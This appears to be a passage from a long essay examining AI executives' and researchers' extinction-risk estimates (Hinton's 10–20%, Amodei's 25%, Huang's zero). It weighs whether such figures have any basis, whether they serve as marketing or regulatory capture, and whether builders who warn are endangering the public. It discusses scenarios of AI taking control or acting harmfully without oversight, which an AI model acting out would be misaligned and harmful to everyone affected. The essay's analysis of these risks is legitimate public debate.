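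Geoffrey Hinton has expressed such a duty most plainly. He left Google in 2023 to speak freely, and that spring he told an audience in Cambridge, "I decided to shout fire," adding that he didn't know which way to run, according to New Statesman's *The men who made the future* (2023). In an interview with Zhao (2025), he said he had wanted to explain that an AI smarter than us may not need us and may take over, a risk people didn't seem to understand. In a 2026 documentary, he says that his reputation makes him a spokesman and that he has a duty to use it, according to Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale”, Geoffrey Hinton*. His duty comes from being an expert people listen to, since he no longer has a laboratory's secrets to disclose.

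In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, Ojha defends Dario Amodei on similar grounds, as someone unusually close to the frontier who feels "a genuine obligation" to describe what he expects. But a duty based on private knowledge requires more than a percentage, because an executive who has seen worrying test results and tells the public only "25%" has left out the evidence that others could check.

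### What a number adds

Hinton did not always give numbers. According to the post *Geoffrey Hinton—Full "not inconceivable" quote*, a CBS interviewer asked him in March 2023 for the chances of AI wiping out humanity. He laughed, said they were somewhere between 0 and 100 percent, and added only that it was "not inconceivable". That answer is hard to dispute or act on. His later estimate of 10–20% was specific enough to dispute, and in October 2026 Jensen Huang called it unscientific and harmful. Defenders of the numbers should welcome such criticism, because the public learns very little from a claim that nobody can dispute.

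Hinton's remarks of September 2026 were more informative. In the BBC interview of 9 September, he accepted 10% within a decade as "not an unreasonable estimate" and said "Yes" when the presenter repeated the figure, as NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026) reports. He also said it would be "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1%, according to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* He had once expected the danger in 30 to 50 years, then in 10 to 20, and now thought it might be ten years away or less. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), adds that he did not explain why the period had shortened.

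The time limit matters as much as the percentage here. A month earlier, the press had reported Hinton's estimate as 10–20% over thirty years. A 10% risk within ten years is one and a half to three times as high per decade, although the percentage is the same or lower. Either Hinton had become much more worried in a few weeks or he doesn't tie his percentages firmly to a period.

The second explanation is more likely, given how he describes the numbers. NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call* reports that he told NDTV his 10–20% was more of a "gut feeling" than a scientific estimate. Infobae's *El ‘padrino de la IA’ advierte sobre el desarrollo de esta tecnología* (2026) relays a Guardian interview in which he said that the point of giving numbers is to convey that the risk is serious, and that nobody knows how serious. His estimate is therefore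 precise enough to distinguish a 10% risk from a 1% risk, but not from a 15% risk.

### A small chance of an immense loss

Hinton told the Guardian that if people hear a bus has a 10% chance of crashing, they don't get on it. He added that AI differs from other dangers because there is no second chance if it takes control. Written out in full, the argument has four steps:

1. The expected loss from a danger is its probability multiplied by the harm it would do. A 10% chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of 800 million lives.
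2. A precaution is worth taking if it prevents more expected loss than it costs. A measure that removes a tenth of the risk, cutting it from 10% to 9%, saves 80 million expected lives.
3. The estimate can be badly wrong without changing that conclusion. If the true risk is 1%, the same measure saves 8 million expected lives. At the 0.38% that superforecasters gave in the 2022 tournament, it saves about 3 million.
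4. Extinction can't be reversed, and nobody would be left to learn from the mistake. Waiting for proof is therefore itself a gamble, and the loss may also include everyone who would have been born later.

This is a good argument for taking some precautions, and it explains why many people who distrust the numbers still want action. It fails when the size of the loss replaces a good reason to believe in the danger. For example, some members of the public put extinction by AI at 1 in 30 million when asked for odds. For people alive today, that is an expected loss of about 270 lives, which wouldn't justify an expensive policy. Counting 100 trillion future people as well raises the expected loss to more than 3 million lives, although nobody has learned anything new about AI.

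Anyone could do the same with any disaster that is impossible to rule out. Safety rules could themselves lead to extinction by delaying a defence against some plague, and the same reasoning would then support the opposite policy just as strongly. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after an imagined unarmed robber who promises his victim an astronomical reward for handing over a wallet. The victim would have to agree if a big enough promise outweighed any amount of doubt.

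Hinton's 10% is far from that range, and so is 0.38%, or about 1 in 260. The argument still holds if an estimate is ten times too high, but not if it is a million times too high, so it still needs reasons to think the risk isn't tiny. Huang is disputing this when he says the estimates have no scientific basis, and pointing to the size of the loss doesn't answer him.

The bus comparison also leaves out the harm that caution can do. A passenger who refuses to board can usually take another bus. Amodei hopes that AI could compress a century of medical progress into five or ten years. If he is right, a long delay would also lead to deaths, and step 2 has to include them. A 10% risk of extinction would probably still justify a delay of some years, but the case for delay is weaker at 0.38%.

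### Evidence that the speakers mean it

The fear of AI is much older than the companies that now build it. Alan Turing said in 1951 that once machines could think, we should eventually expect them "to take control". The AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that it was "demonstrably false" to call talk of extinction a corporate publicity stunt. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, he said that the concerns go back decades and that he had been working in the field long before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

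That shows that the companies did not invent the idea, but a company could still adopt an old fear because it is useful. Krueger acknowledged that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product. He thought that, for the most part, they were desperate because they could see that they were a few years from building something that scared them, and that they wanted someone to step in and defuse the race.

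People's sacrifices are better evidence of their beliefs. Coxon resigned shortly before Anthropic's expected share sale and wrote that the fear inside the companies was "not a marketing stunt". His resignation is good evidence that he was sincere, but much weaker evidence about the executives, whom he did not name. Hinton no longer works for a laboratory, so wanting to sell an AI model can't explain why he found 10% reasonable.

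The evidence about executives who stay is more mixed. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, notes that Amodei has warned of the same dangers for years. Kahn reads the essay as both a marketing message and a call to action, and doesn't think this makes Amodei insincere. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which weakens the suspicion that they talk about extinction to get rich. They still have reasons to want the company to grow, including having more to give away.

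Another test is whether a company accepts rules that would burden it. Hinton thinks the companies fail, saying in NDTV's *You Have A Tiger Cub For A Pet* that they claim to want regulation but on the whole reject any particular proposal. Anthropic is at least a partial exception. Amodei says in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that the company helped to pass laws in California, New York and Illinois that require developers to disclose their safety procedures. He now wants compulsory outside testing of the largest models and a government power to block those that present unacceptable risks. Hinton's charge still has some basis in Anthropic's case, because the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains in thezvi's *On The Adolescence of Technology* that the company earlier called for minimal intervention when arguing against SB 1047, a California bill that he considered quite narrow.

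Hinton told the Guardian that Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Sam Altman understand the risks but would rather have the money, according to Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'*. If he is right, their warnings are sincere, but their sincerity does not excuse what they do afterwards.

### How Amodei defends his warnings

Amodei has explained himself at greater length than any other chief executive of an AI company. In January 2026 he published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay he described as an attempt to "jolt people awake". Its first rule for discussing the risks of AI is to avoid "doomerism", by which he means both the belief that doom is inevitable, which he calls false and self-fulfilling, and a quasi-religious way of thinking about the danger. The second is to admit uncertainty, including the possibility that AI will advance much more slowly than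 he expects.

His objection to doomerism probably explains why he told Axios that he hated the term p(doom) before giving his 25% estimate. The term makes catastrophe sound like a fate people can only predict, and he wants them to see it as a danger they can reduce. He also thinks public attention follows fashion more than evidence. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), he wrote that talk of AI had swung from doom to opportunity even though "we are considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023".

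The June essay describes why it was difficult to warn people early. A few years ago, people who looked only at what AI could then do saw something like a new consumer app and were hard to convince. Even willing lawmakers would have struggled, because nobody knew what form the dangers would take, and rules written too soon might have missed them. Anthropic therefore asked for transparency first and for binding rules once the risks were clearer. This reasonably explains the policy, but not why he chose 25% over 5% or 50%.

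Interviewers have asked Dario Amodei about the charge that he exaggerates danger to help his business. He replied on *60 Minutes* that some of his claims "can be verified now" while others depend on the future, and that "we're calling it as best we can" (CBS News, *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*). He defended his honesty without claiming that his forecasts are accurate, which is about as much as anyone can do when defending a subjective probability.

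Mowshowitz objects that Amodei says too little, writing of "autonomy risks" where he could write that AI might take over or that everyone might die. He adds that a warning can be so restrained that nobody notices it. This is a serious problem for anyone who justifies the warnings by a duty of candour, since that duty also covers plain wording. Amodei was blunter on stage, where he gave his 25% figure, than in much of the essay.

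### Why they warn and go on building

Many people find it absurd to say that a technology may kill everyone and then work on it. Those who do both usually give two reasons. The first is that others would build it anyway. When Ilya Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist, he did not think that stopping OpenAI's research would solve the problems, according to Hinton in The Spectator's *Geoffrey Hinton, the ‘godfather of AI,’ on the dangers that lie ahead*. Amodei gives a geopolitical version of this reason, which Semafor summarises as the need for democracies to move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe.

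The second reason is that a careful developer can change how others behave. Amodei told *60 Minutes* that AI development is an experiment and that Anthropic is trying to put "bumpers or guardrails" on it. In January he cited Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model to follow written principles, as an example and said that other companies had since adopted parts of it. Anthropic also supports disclosure laws, which bind its rivals as well.

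These reasons are consistent with a high estimate of the danger, because a company should carry on if its presence lowers the total risk and stop if it raises it. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of catastrophe would be 25% if Anthropic closed. If its safety methods take three percentage points off that and the extra competition adds two, the chance with Anthropic is 24%, and it should carry on. If those two figures are swapped, the chance is 26%, and it should stop. No company appears to have published an estimate of either effect, so outsiders can't tell which case applies.

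Google's experience suggests the competition effect is large. Hinton says Google had chatbots for a long time and responsibly held them back, but could do so only while it led the field. He says Google had no choice but to release its own once OpenAI gave ChatGPT to Microsoft. A company that wants to set a careful example may therefore have to build faster to stay ahead.

The main objection is that every competitor can reason the same way. Each company may be right that its own departure would change little, and each may sincerely think itself the most careful, yet together they produce the race that all of them call dangerous. Quartz makes this point about Amodei, who asks society to restrain a gold rush that he is helping to lead. He and six colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic to develop AI more safely, which added another company to the race. *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*, by mindrevolution,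 quotes Hinton as saying that Anthropic is now "caught in a bind" because it has to raise money to compete.

Hinton once saw no chance of a pause because the United States and China were competing. By November 2026, according to *Кръстникът на съвременния AI* in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 часа, he was telling Channel 4 News that he welcomed Anthropic's openness about the risks but did not accept that the West must keep building more powerful AI to stay ahead of China.

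Amodei's answer is to ask for limits that apply to everyone. If a company says it would stop only if its rivals did, it can show that it means this by supporting rules that bind them all, as he did in June. In September he went further and called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. Mediafax's *Afirmația surprinzătoare a unuia dintre „nașii AI”* reports that he proposed three steps and said Anthropic would take the first unilaterally. Altman and Demis Hassabis also backed calls to pace development.

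The first step is to let outside evaluators work inside the company, which may make the company safer but doesn't slow it down. The other two steps, coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries, depend on other companies and governments agreeing. Until they do, Anthropic can go on building without contradicting anything Amodei has said.

Krueger thinks this gives up too easily. He told the Canadian committee that the executives are wrong to believe nobody can stop the race, because they all depend on huge numbers of specialised chips and the energy to run them. If governments controlled the chip supply, it might no longer be true that "others would build it anyway". He also named less flattering reasons for carrying on, including wanting to make a great deal of money and, for some people in the industry, wanting to see AI replace humanity.

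## The view that the numbers are guesses or promotion

Sceptics complain that nothing supports the executives' figures and that the companies gain by publicising them, and they often treat these as one complaint. Each needs its own evidence, because an unsupported figure can be an honest mistake and a company can profit from a figure that happens to be right.

### Whether any method could support a figure

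Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, have made the most careful case that nothing supports the figures. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that forecasters could try to convince a sceptic with past frequencies, a model of how the event would come about, or their own judgement, but that all three fail for extinction by AI.

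Estimating a probability from past frequencies requires a reference class, a set of earlier events similar enough to the one in question. Political forecasters use quite loose ones. No country had left the eurozone by 2015, but a forecaster could still compare a Greek exit with other withdrawals from international agreements. For AI, people have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that none of these indicates whether anyone can build a superintelligence or whether humans would lose control of it, which they consider the main unknowns.

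A good model can make up for a lack of past cases, as it does for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Together these give a usable probability for a catastrophe that nobody has witnessed. No comparable model exists for AI, because the unknowns concern technical progress and politics rather than physics. Each input to Joseph Carlsmith's six-step calculation is a judgement, although the calculation looks like the asteroid model.

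That leaves judgement as the basis for the estimates, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. The forecasters' written reasons contained much the same speculation about superintelligent AI that anyone might offer.

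Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a good track record can't rule out a habit of overstating small risks. In their thought experiment, forecaster F always states the true probability. Forecaster G does too, except that G never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the two differ on only one question in a hundred. Under the logarithmic score, which grades forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of scoring better.

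This number is so large partly because F and G answer different questions, so luck in which questions each one gets outweighs the difference in skill. If they answer the same questions, F's average advantage is about ε²/4 per question, where ε is G's floor of 0.01, and about 100,000 questions would be enough to detect it. If every question concerned an event less likely than 1%, about a thousand would be enough. A habit of exaggerating rare dangers is therefore easier to detect than the essay suggests. But a forecaster who had passed such a test on bank failures or earthquakes might still be wrong about AI.

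Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and because a high p(doom) can be a way to show commitment to the cause in AI safety circles. Both would inflate an executive's figure even if he were not trying to sell anything.

They object to governments restricting people's freedom because of such numbers, since a government owes the public a justification and a bare percentage doesn't provide one. They don't conclude that the numbers are worthless, and they don't object to companies using forecasts in their own decisions. An executive deciding whether to train a larger model therefore can't cite the essay as a reason to ignore the danger.

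Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind applies a similar standard to herself, telling Fortune (2026) that anything more specific than "not zero" would be "just me guessing". According to Basir, she would still find it irresponsible to stop discussing the danger, given the speed of progress. She told Time that the severity of the risks had struck her during her job interview at DeepMind, when she kept wondering whether she could tuck her twin daughters in at night. Her caution about numbers is reasonable, but "not zero" covers both one in a billion and nine in ten, so listeners learn less from it than they would from even a rough range.

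Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer who worked for many years at Meta, disputes a premise of the forecasts. He thinks large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, will not lead to human-level intelligence. Attack of the Fanboy lists him with Gary Marcus and Melanie Mitchell among researchers who doubt that today's neural networks are evidence that uncontrollable superintelligence is imminent. If they are right, Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade is probably much too high. Their argument is weaker against estimates with no time limit, because someone may find another method later.

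### The number behind a refusal

The main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that a government can't avoid acting on some probability, even if it never states one. Suppose a safety rule would cost $50 billion and cut the extinction risk by a tenth, and the government values each of eight billion lives at $1 million. If it rejects the rule as too expensive, it is acting as though the risk were below about 1 in 16,000, but nobody can dispute that figure because the government hasn't stated it.

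The government might also reject the rule because it doubts that the rule would work, in which case nobody could infer the size of the risk from its refusal. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A commenter on their essay objected that if the risk is so hard to estimate, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it either. The commenter was right, because Narayanan and Kapoor's claim rests on the same kind of judgement that they reject in others.

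Their better defence is that whoever wants to restrict freedom bears the burden of proof. This is a sound principle for most laws, because a legislature can wait for evidence and act later. It is less convincing for extinction, and they concede in their own essay that concrete evidence may arrive too late.

A second commenter raised a problem for both sides. To judge a policy, a government has to know how much the policy would change the risk, compared with a future in which nobody takes precautions. Climate scientists can describe such a future fairly well. But AI companies try to make their systems controllable simply because customers want products that follow instructions, so a future with advanced AI and no safety work isn't realistic.

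The Doom Debates podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding Bayesian epistemology, which allows people to assign probabilities even to one-off events. This mostly misses their point, because they agree that people can do so but object that these particular estimates have too little support to justify imposing burdens on others.

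Rough probabilities are more useful when they change with the evidence. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the estimated chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, less than two weeks before Russia invaded. Press commentary at the time was divided. Executives could give the public similarly useful estimates by answering the same question every year and explaining any change. Dario Amodei has come closest, with estimates in 2023 and 2025, but he described the bad outcome differently each time, so readers cannot tell whether his view changed.

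### Huang's zero

In CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* (2026), Huang says that the predictions are not grounded in science and that the chance of extinction by 2030 is 0%. He may be nearly right about so short a period. If the superforecasters' 0.38% chance by 2100 is spread evenly over the years, the chance by the end of 2030 is about 0.02%, which most people would call zero in conversation.

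Huang was presumably speaking loosely, because a probability of exactly zero is much harder to defend than a small one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, multiplies the old probability by a factor that depends on the new evidence, and zero multiplied by anything is still zero. Someone who assigned a probability of zero couldn't change his mind, whatever AI systems did.

He has also made the claim without a time limit, calling the idea that AI will end humanity "complete nonsense" in a July interview, Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with an earlier interview, covered by TechSpot, in which he said that nobody really knows how AI will affect our lives and gave no direct answer about Elon Musk's 20%. If nobody knows, he needs as much support for saying the risk will always be zero as Musk does for his 20%.

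Huang's practical reasons are stronger. He told Axios that overreaction could slow the adoption of AI and weaken the United States, and that policymakers should consult more than "one or two" chief executives before restricting it. He also argues that AI companies already have to obey laws on product liability and cybersecurity. This is a fair point about ordinary defects, but it doesn't help much with extinction, because product liability mostly compensates people after the harm and no one would be alive to bring a claim.

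### How fear might pay

Critics have proposed several ways in which warnings of extinction could benefit the companies that issue them, the simplest being advertising. "Doomsaying is great marketing," the law professor Ryan Calo wrote in Undark in 2023, shortly after many executives had signed the one-sentence statement on extinction. He argues that businesses will assume a technology that could end human existence can also do a great deal else, and will fear falling behind if they don't use it. Calo thinks governments could make the same assumption and decide to invest heavily and regulate lightly so that China doesn't develop the technology first.

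Investors might respond in a similar way. Extinction would wipe out every investment, so the danger gives them no reason to prefer a supermarket's shares to an AI company's, while the claim that AI is immensely powerful makes the AI company look more valuable. Commentators in September 2026 noted that Anthropic's warnings came shortly before its expected share sale. But the same warnings make a pause or a strict law more likely, and either would hurt Anthropic far more than a supermarket. Overall, the warnings could raise or lower Anthropic's share price.

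Another proposed benefit is regulatory capture, in which a company shapes rules to its own advantage. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* (Lichtenberg, 2025) quotes an Nvidia spokesperson who accused Amodei of "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source", meaning AI models that anyone can download and modify. A compulsory $5 million safety audit would cost a company with annual revenue of $10 billion 0.05% of that revenue, but would cost a company with annual revenue of $10 million half of it.

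Amodei said it was an "outrageous lie" that he wants to control the industry because he thinks only he can build AI safely. Anthropic added that he had asked for a national transparency standard that would also cover Anthropic. Neither reply fully answers Nvidia, because a rule that binds every company can still hurt some more than others. The outside testing that Amodei proposed in 2026 is a better answer because it would apply to the largest models. Most small companies would avoid the cost, though a well-funded developer of open models might not.

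Calo expected companies to benefit from rules that were too light. He predicted that efforts to "mitigate the risk of extinction" would amount to vague white papers, workshops and donations to sympathetic laboratories. Huang made a related suggestion, according to Attack of the Fanboy, that companies asking for new AI rules may want to avoid responsibilities they have under existing law. The critics disagree about whether fear leads to rules that are too heavy for competitors or too light for the companies that asked for them. A single law could do both, but critics who make that claim should identify the law they mean.

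Calo also argues that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI is already causing, including errors, bias, surveillance, lost jobs and energy use. Fixing these costs money now, and investors had recently rewarded technology companies for laying off many of their privacy, security and ethics staff. Addressing a distant danger costs much less, and Calo thinks public attention is too limited to deal properly with both.

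This is plausible, but he doesn't measure how much attention the warnings took away from other problems. His prediction about white papers and workshops was also only partly right, because several states now require developers to disclose their safety procedures. That is more than he expected, though still a light burden. One reader replied under his essay that slowing AI development would also reduce the present harms.

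### Motive and evidence

In May 2026 Huang thought that people who warned of an AI apocalypse were trying to help, although he expected their predictions to backfire (Ma, 2026). By September he was attributing the warnings to ulterior motives, and he suggested several, ranging from politics to a wish for attention. *They must be doing it for ulterior reasons* (Hong, 2026) takes its title from this explanation. The word "must" suggests that he inferred the motive from the weakness of the predictions, but sincere people often make weak predictions too, as he had assumed in May.

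Amodei and Sam Altman had meanwhile called for slower development, which would probably reduce demand for Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's quarterly revenue had just reached $96.2 billion, more than double that of a year earlier. Anthropic also supports export controls, which limit where Nvidia can sell its best chips. Asked about his own interest, Huang said that Nvidia's value depends on the safe deployment of AI. Amodei could say the same of Anthropic, so a listener who discounts either man's claims because of his interests should discount both.

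The dates of the statements provide some evidence about motive. Shane Legg gave his range of 5–50% on Less Wrong in 2011, a year after he co-founded DeepMind. He had a company to promote, but the site's readers, many of whom already worried about AI, were an unlikely market. Altman published his essay on superhuman AI in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch. He was a startup investor and may already have been thinking about starting a laboratory, but he had no AI model to sell.

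Altman's later remarks fit the promotional theory better. In late 2023 he told an interviewer that he didn't think we were all going to go extinct, and his September 2024 essay on the future of AI didn't mention extinction. Warnings may have helped him recruit worried researchers to a non-profit laboratory, then become awkward once OpenAI was selling to businesses. He may also have changed his mind. But in October 2025 he still answered "Yes" when asked whether superintelligence was the greatest threat to mankind's existence.

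If fear reliably sold AI, more AI companies would use it. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving. Mark Zuckerberg once said that fears of an AI takeover were "more hysterical" than valid. Both men run companies that have invested heavily in AI, but those companies also have other products and older reputations to protect, so their statements are only moderate evidence against the advertising theory.

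Huang told Axios that scaring workers and companies away from AI is a greater danger than the catastrophes people predict. If the warnings do scare companies away, AI companies lose customers. He can still argue that the warnings benefit the executives who make them, but only if favourable rules or publicity are worth more than the lost sales, and he hasn't shown that they are.

Amodei's fights with the Pentagon and the White House were about how the government should use and deploy AI, so they don't show that his 25% estimate harmed him. His reaction to being called a "doomer" is slightly better evidence that the estimate isn't promotion. He told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that the label makes him "very angry", which suggests that he doesn't regard it as good publicity. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet to align superintelligence also seems unlikely to be meant as promotion.

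The warnings have attracted attention, as the spread of Jacob Coxon's posts showed, but it is much less clear whether they have brought in customers or raised valuations. Rapid growth at a company whose leader warns of catastrophe is weak evidence that the warnings helped, because Nvidia's revenue doubled under a chief executive who says the risk is zero. A proper test would compare similar buyers or investors who had and had not heard the warnings, but nobody appears to have published one.

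People can be sincere about the risk and still benefit commercially from warning about it. Calo, who counts some of the signatories of the 2023 statement among his mentors and friends, believes that most of them are genuinely concerned. Amodei's fear and his sales pitch rest on the same belief. He told Kantrowitz that he is one of the most bullish people about how fast AI will improve, which is also why he thinks the risks are getting closer. Investors would naturally be glad to hear that AI is improving quickly, so he can profit from saying what he believes.

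A commercial interest is still a good reason to check an estimate for bias. Estimates from people who don't run AI companies vary too much to provide that check. Geoffrey Hinton's private estimate is more than a hundred times the superforecasters' median, and Amodei's 25% falls between them. Until disinterested people agree more closely, nobody can tell whether Amodei's position has raised or lowered his estimate, or by how much.

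## The view that the speakers are threatening or endangering the public

Some critics believe the executives mean what they say, and are angrier than those who suspect the warnings are a sales pitch. They argue that an executive who believes his work may kill everyone should stop, and that one who states that belief publicly and continues is either confessing to a wrong or threatening the people who hear him.

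### Who makes these charges

Nobody appears to have counted how often people make each accusation, but recklessness seems to be the most common. Accusations of making threats come mostly from headlines and reader comments, and only a few critics complain that the warnings themselves were careless. Most of the accusers are journalists, campaigners and academics from other fields rather than lawyers. According to Axios, many people saw Evan Hubinger's post as a communications blunder or fear-based marketing.

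The plainest accusation of a threat is the headline of Newport's essay, *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, which responds to the posts by Hubinger and his colleague Samuel Marks. In the essay itself, Newport, a computer scientist, accuses Anthropic's staff of recklessness rather than of making a threat. He writes that they think they are building "a weapon of mass destruction" which they probably can't keep from deploying by accident, and that they "have no interest in stopping". That charge is overstated, because in the posts he quotes neither man calls AI a weapon or refuses to stop.

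One of Newport's readers commented that such a statement from someone in an influential position "feels illegal". An anonymous commenter on a Center for AI Safety newsletter argued that the statements prove that AI developers meet the legal definition of terrorists. Terrorists ordinarily aim to frighten or coerce people, and the commenter offers no evidence that AI developers do.

Kayyem (2026), a former US homeland security official with a law degree, comes closer to a legal accusation. In "They are titans. They may also be criminals", she wrote that the tools exist to "criminally punish those who threaten our right to stay alive", referring to Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei. By "threaten" she seems to mean "endanger", so her complaint is more about what the three men do than what they say.

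The economist Dean Baker also wants prosecutions. Baker (2026), in *Sam Altman is Driving Drunk, Let Him Face the Consequences*, argues that executives who push ahead without safeguards resemble drunk drivers, whom we jail for raising the chance of an accident. He sets extinction aside and gives the examples of an AI system that hacks a city's traffic lights, one that falsifies a drug trial and one that scrambles a bank's records. In The National Memo's version of the essay, *If Tech Bro Sam Altman 'Drives Drunk,' Let Him Face Criminal Prosecution*, he calls each of these "millions or even billions of times more likely" than extinction. If so, the chance of extinction is below one in a million, because no probability can exceed 100%. Baker therefore relies on the executives' knowledge that AI is dangerous but rejects their estimates of extinction.

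Other critics do rely on the estimates. Current Affairs makes the moral charge in the title of its article, *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist*. The news site Zeteo calls it "capitalist nihilism" for people like Hubinger to keep developing something they think might cause extinction, and credits Jacob Coxon with at least having left. *If AI kills us, don't blame the machine* (Galbraith, 2026) compares releasing something after warning that it is dangerous to letting a cable car run away.

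### Threats, warnings and admissions

A warning reports a danger. An admission reveals something about the speaker, such as what he knows or has failed to do. A threat uses the prospect of harm to intimidate people, usually to get something from them.

Suppose a landlord keeps a leaking gas tank in the basement of a block of flats. If an inspector tells the tenants that the tank may explode, she is warning them. If the landlord tells them, he is warning them too, but also admitting that he knows about the leak. He is threatening them only if he adds that he will not fix the leak until they pay more rent.

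In his post, Hubinger warned of a danger and admitted that Anthropic has no plan to align superintelligence and is "not clearly on track" to have one. Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* describes this "admission" as more alarming than the percentage. But Hubinger did not threaten his readers, because he demanded nothing from them and didn't suggest that anyone would harm them if they refused.

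Executives who ask for regulation are a harder case, because "Regulate AI or it may kill you" looks like a demand backed by a threat of harm, and the speaker's company is a source of that harm. In *AI Could Be Dangerous*, the former congressman Adam Kinzinger finds it convenient that Amodei, Altman and Musk agreed on new rules within days of Coxon's posts, but he does not say that anyone staged it.

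Amodei would be making a "regulate us or else" threat if he said that Anthropic would drop its safeguards unless Congress passed his bill. He has said nothing like that. Whether a court would consider a statement a threat is a separate question.

People have good reason to want a threat withdrawn, but if the landlord withdraws his admission, the tank still leaks and the tenants know less about it. David Krueger also told the Canadian committee that it was "commendable" for chief executives to acknowledge the risks, according to openparliament.ca. One can agree with him and still think the executives should stop building the technology.

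### Careless warnings

A warning can be wrong in itself if the speaker frightens people without good evidence or without telling them what they can do. A Fortune columnist (2026) made roughly this complaint about Coxon, who she thought had given too little information and too few "receipts". A friend had asked the columnist what to do about "the impending AI apocalypse", a question she thought everyone should be asking. One could make a similar complaint about Hubinger's post, because he explained only later that he considers the risk from present models low.

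Kinzinger blames Altman for part of the public anger at data centres, after two years of alarming predictions. "You don't get to light the fire and then complain about the smoke," he writes. Those predictions were mainly about lost jobs, so his criticism only indirectly supports a complaint about extinction estimates.

OpenAI executive Chris Lehane has made this accusation against other people. After prosecutors charged a man with throwing an incendiary device at Altman's home, and police said he was carrying an anti-AI document, Lehane said that some of the talk about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas "do have consequences", Gizmodo reports. If that standard is fair, it also applies to Altman's own warnings. But a careful warning about a real danger isn't wrong just because one listener turns to violence.

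It is hard to accuse the speakers of both careless warnings and reckless AI development, because the first complaint is strongest if the danger is imaginary and the second if it is real. The computer scientist Wendy Hall came close to making both. In PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026), she suggests that some of the messaging could be marketing, but also pleads with investors to avoid Anthropic "if that is their value system". The fault would be dishonesty if the posts were marketing, or the decision to keep building AI if they were sincere.

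### The argument in steps

The critics seldom set out their moral argument in full, but it runs roughly as follows:

1. The speaker believes that an activity may kill everyone.
2. He controls part of that activity.
3. The people at risk have not consented.
4. He continues.
5. Therefore he wrongs them, or his words tell them that he will.

The argument also needs the premise that the risk is too large to impose on others. Everyone imposes tiny risks on strangers without asking permission, for instance by driving to work. "May kill everyone" must therefore mean a probability well above that level, as Hubinger's 10% is.

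It is less certain that the speakers believe their own estimates. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, on Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's website If Anyone Builds It, suggests that some executives accept the arguments in the abstract without really expecting their families to die. That would make them less calculating, but it wouldn't excuse them, because someone who runs a dangerous business has a duty to think its dangers through.

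The belief might also be sincere but false. Newport doubts that systems built on language models can become superintelligent. If he is right, an executive who carries on is like a man who pulls the trigger of a gun that he wrongly thinks is loaded. He has shown contempt for other people's lives without putting them in danger. Newport therefore needs a separate argument that the companies endanger people. He says that AI agents with hacking tools, few safety checks and days of unsupervised running time will cause serious harm without being superintelligent.

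Some speakers have much more control over the danger than others. A chief executive can stop his company's next training run. Hubinger's job is to reduce the danger, so his resignation might leave the public worse off. According to PC Gamer, Stuart Russell testified that Demis Hassabis had described being in a race that the companies "couldn't pull out of". Hassabis can't end the race alone, but Google could leave it. Whether leaving would help depends on whether others would build the same systems anyway.

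Musk's reasoning is harder to defend. The same website quotes him as saying that AI was coming whether he took part or not, and "I'd rather be a participant". He also said he would at least like to be alive to see it happen, even if it turned out badly. If one more competitor makes the race even slightly more dangerous, his wish to see the outcome doesn't justify the added risk to other people's lives.

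The companies have continued, but with some restraint. Axios describes them as going full speed ahead while all but begging for regulation or a pause. Eastern Eye reports that Anthropic froze and overhauled part of its training infrastructure after finding that its checks couldn't keep up. An executive who slows down, pays for safety research and asks for binding rules wrongs people less than one who does none of these, but he still wrongs them if the remaining risk is too high and he could reduce it further.

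If the argument succeeds, the wrongful act is building the system rather than speaking about the risk. An executive who built the same system and said nothing about the risk would endanger the same people and also deprive them of a chance to object.

### The taxi and the bridge

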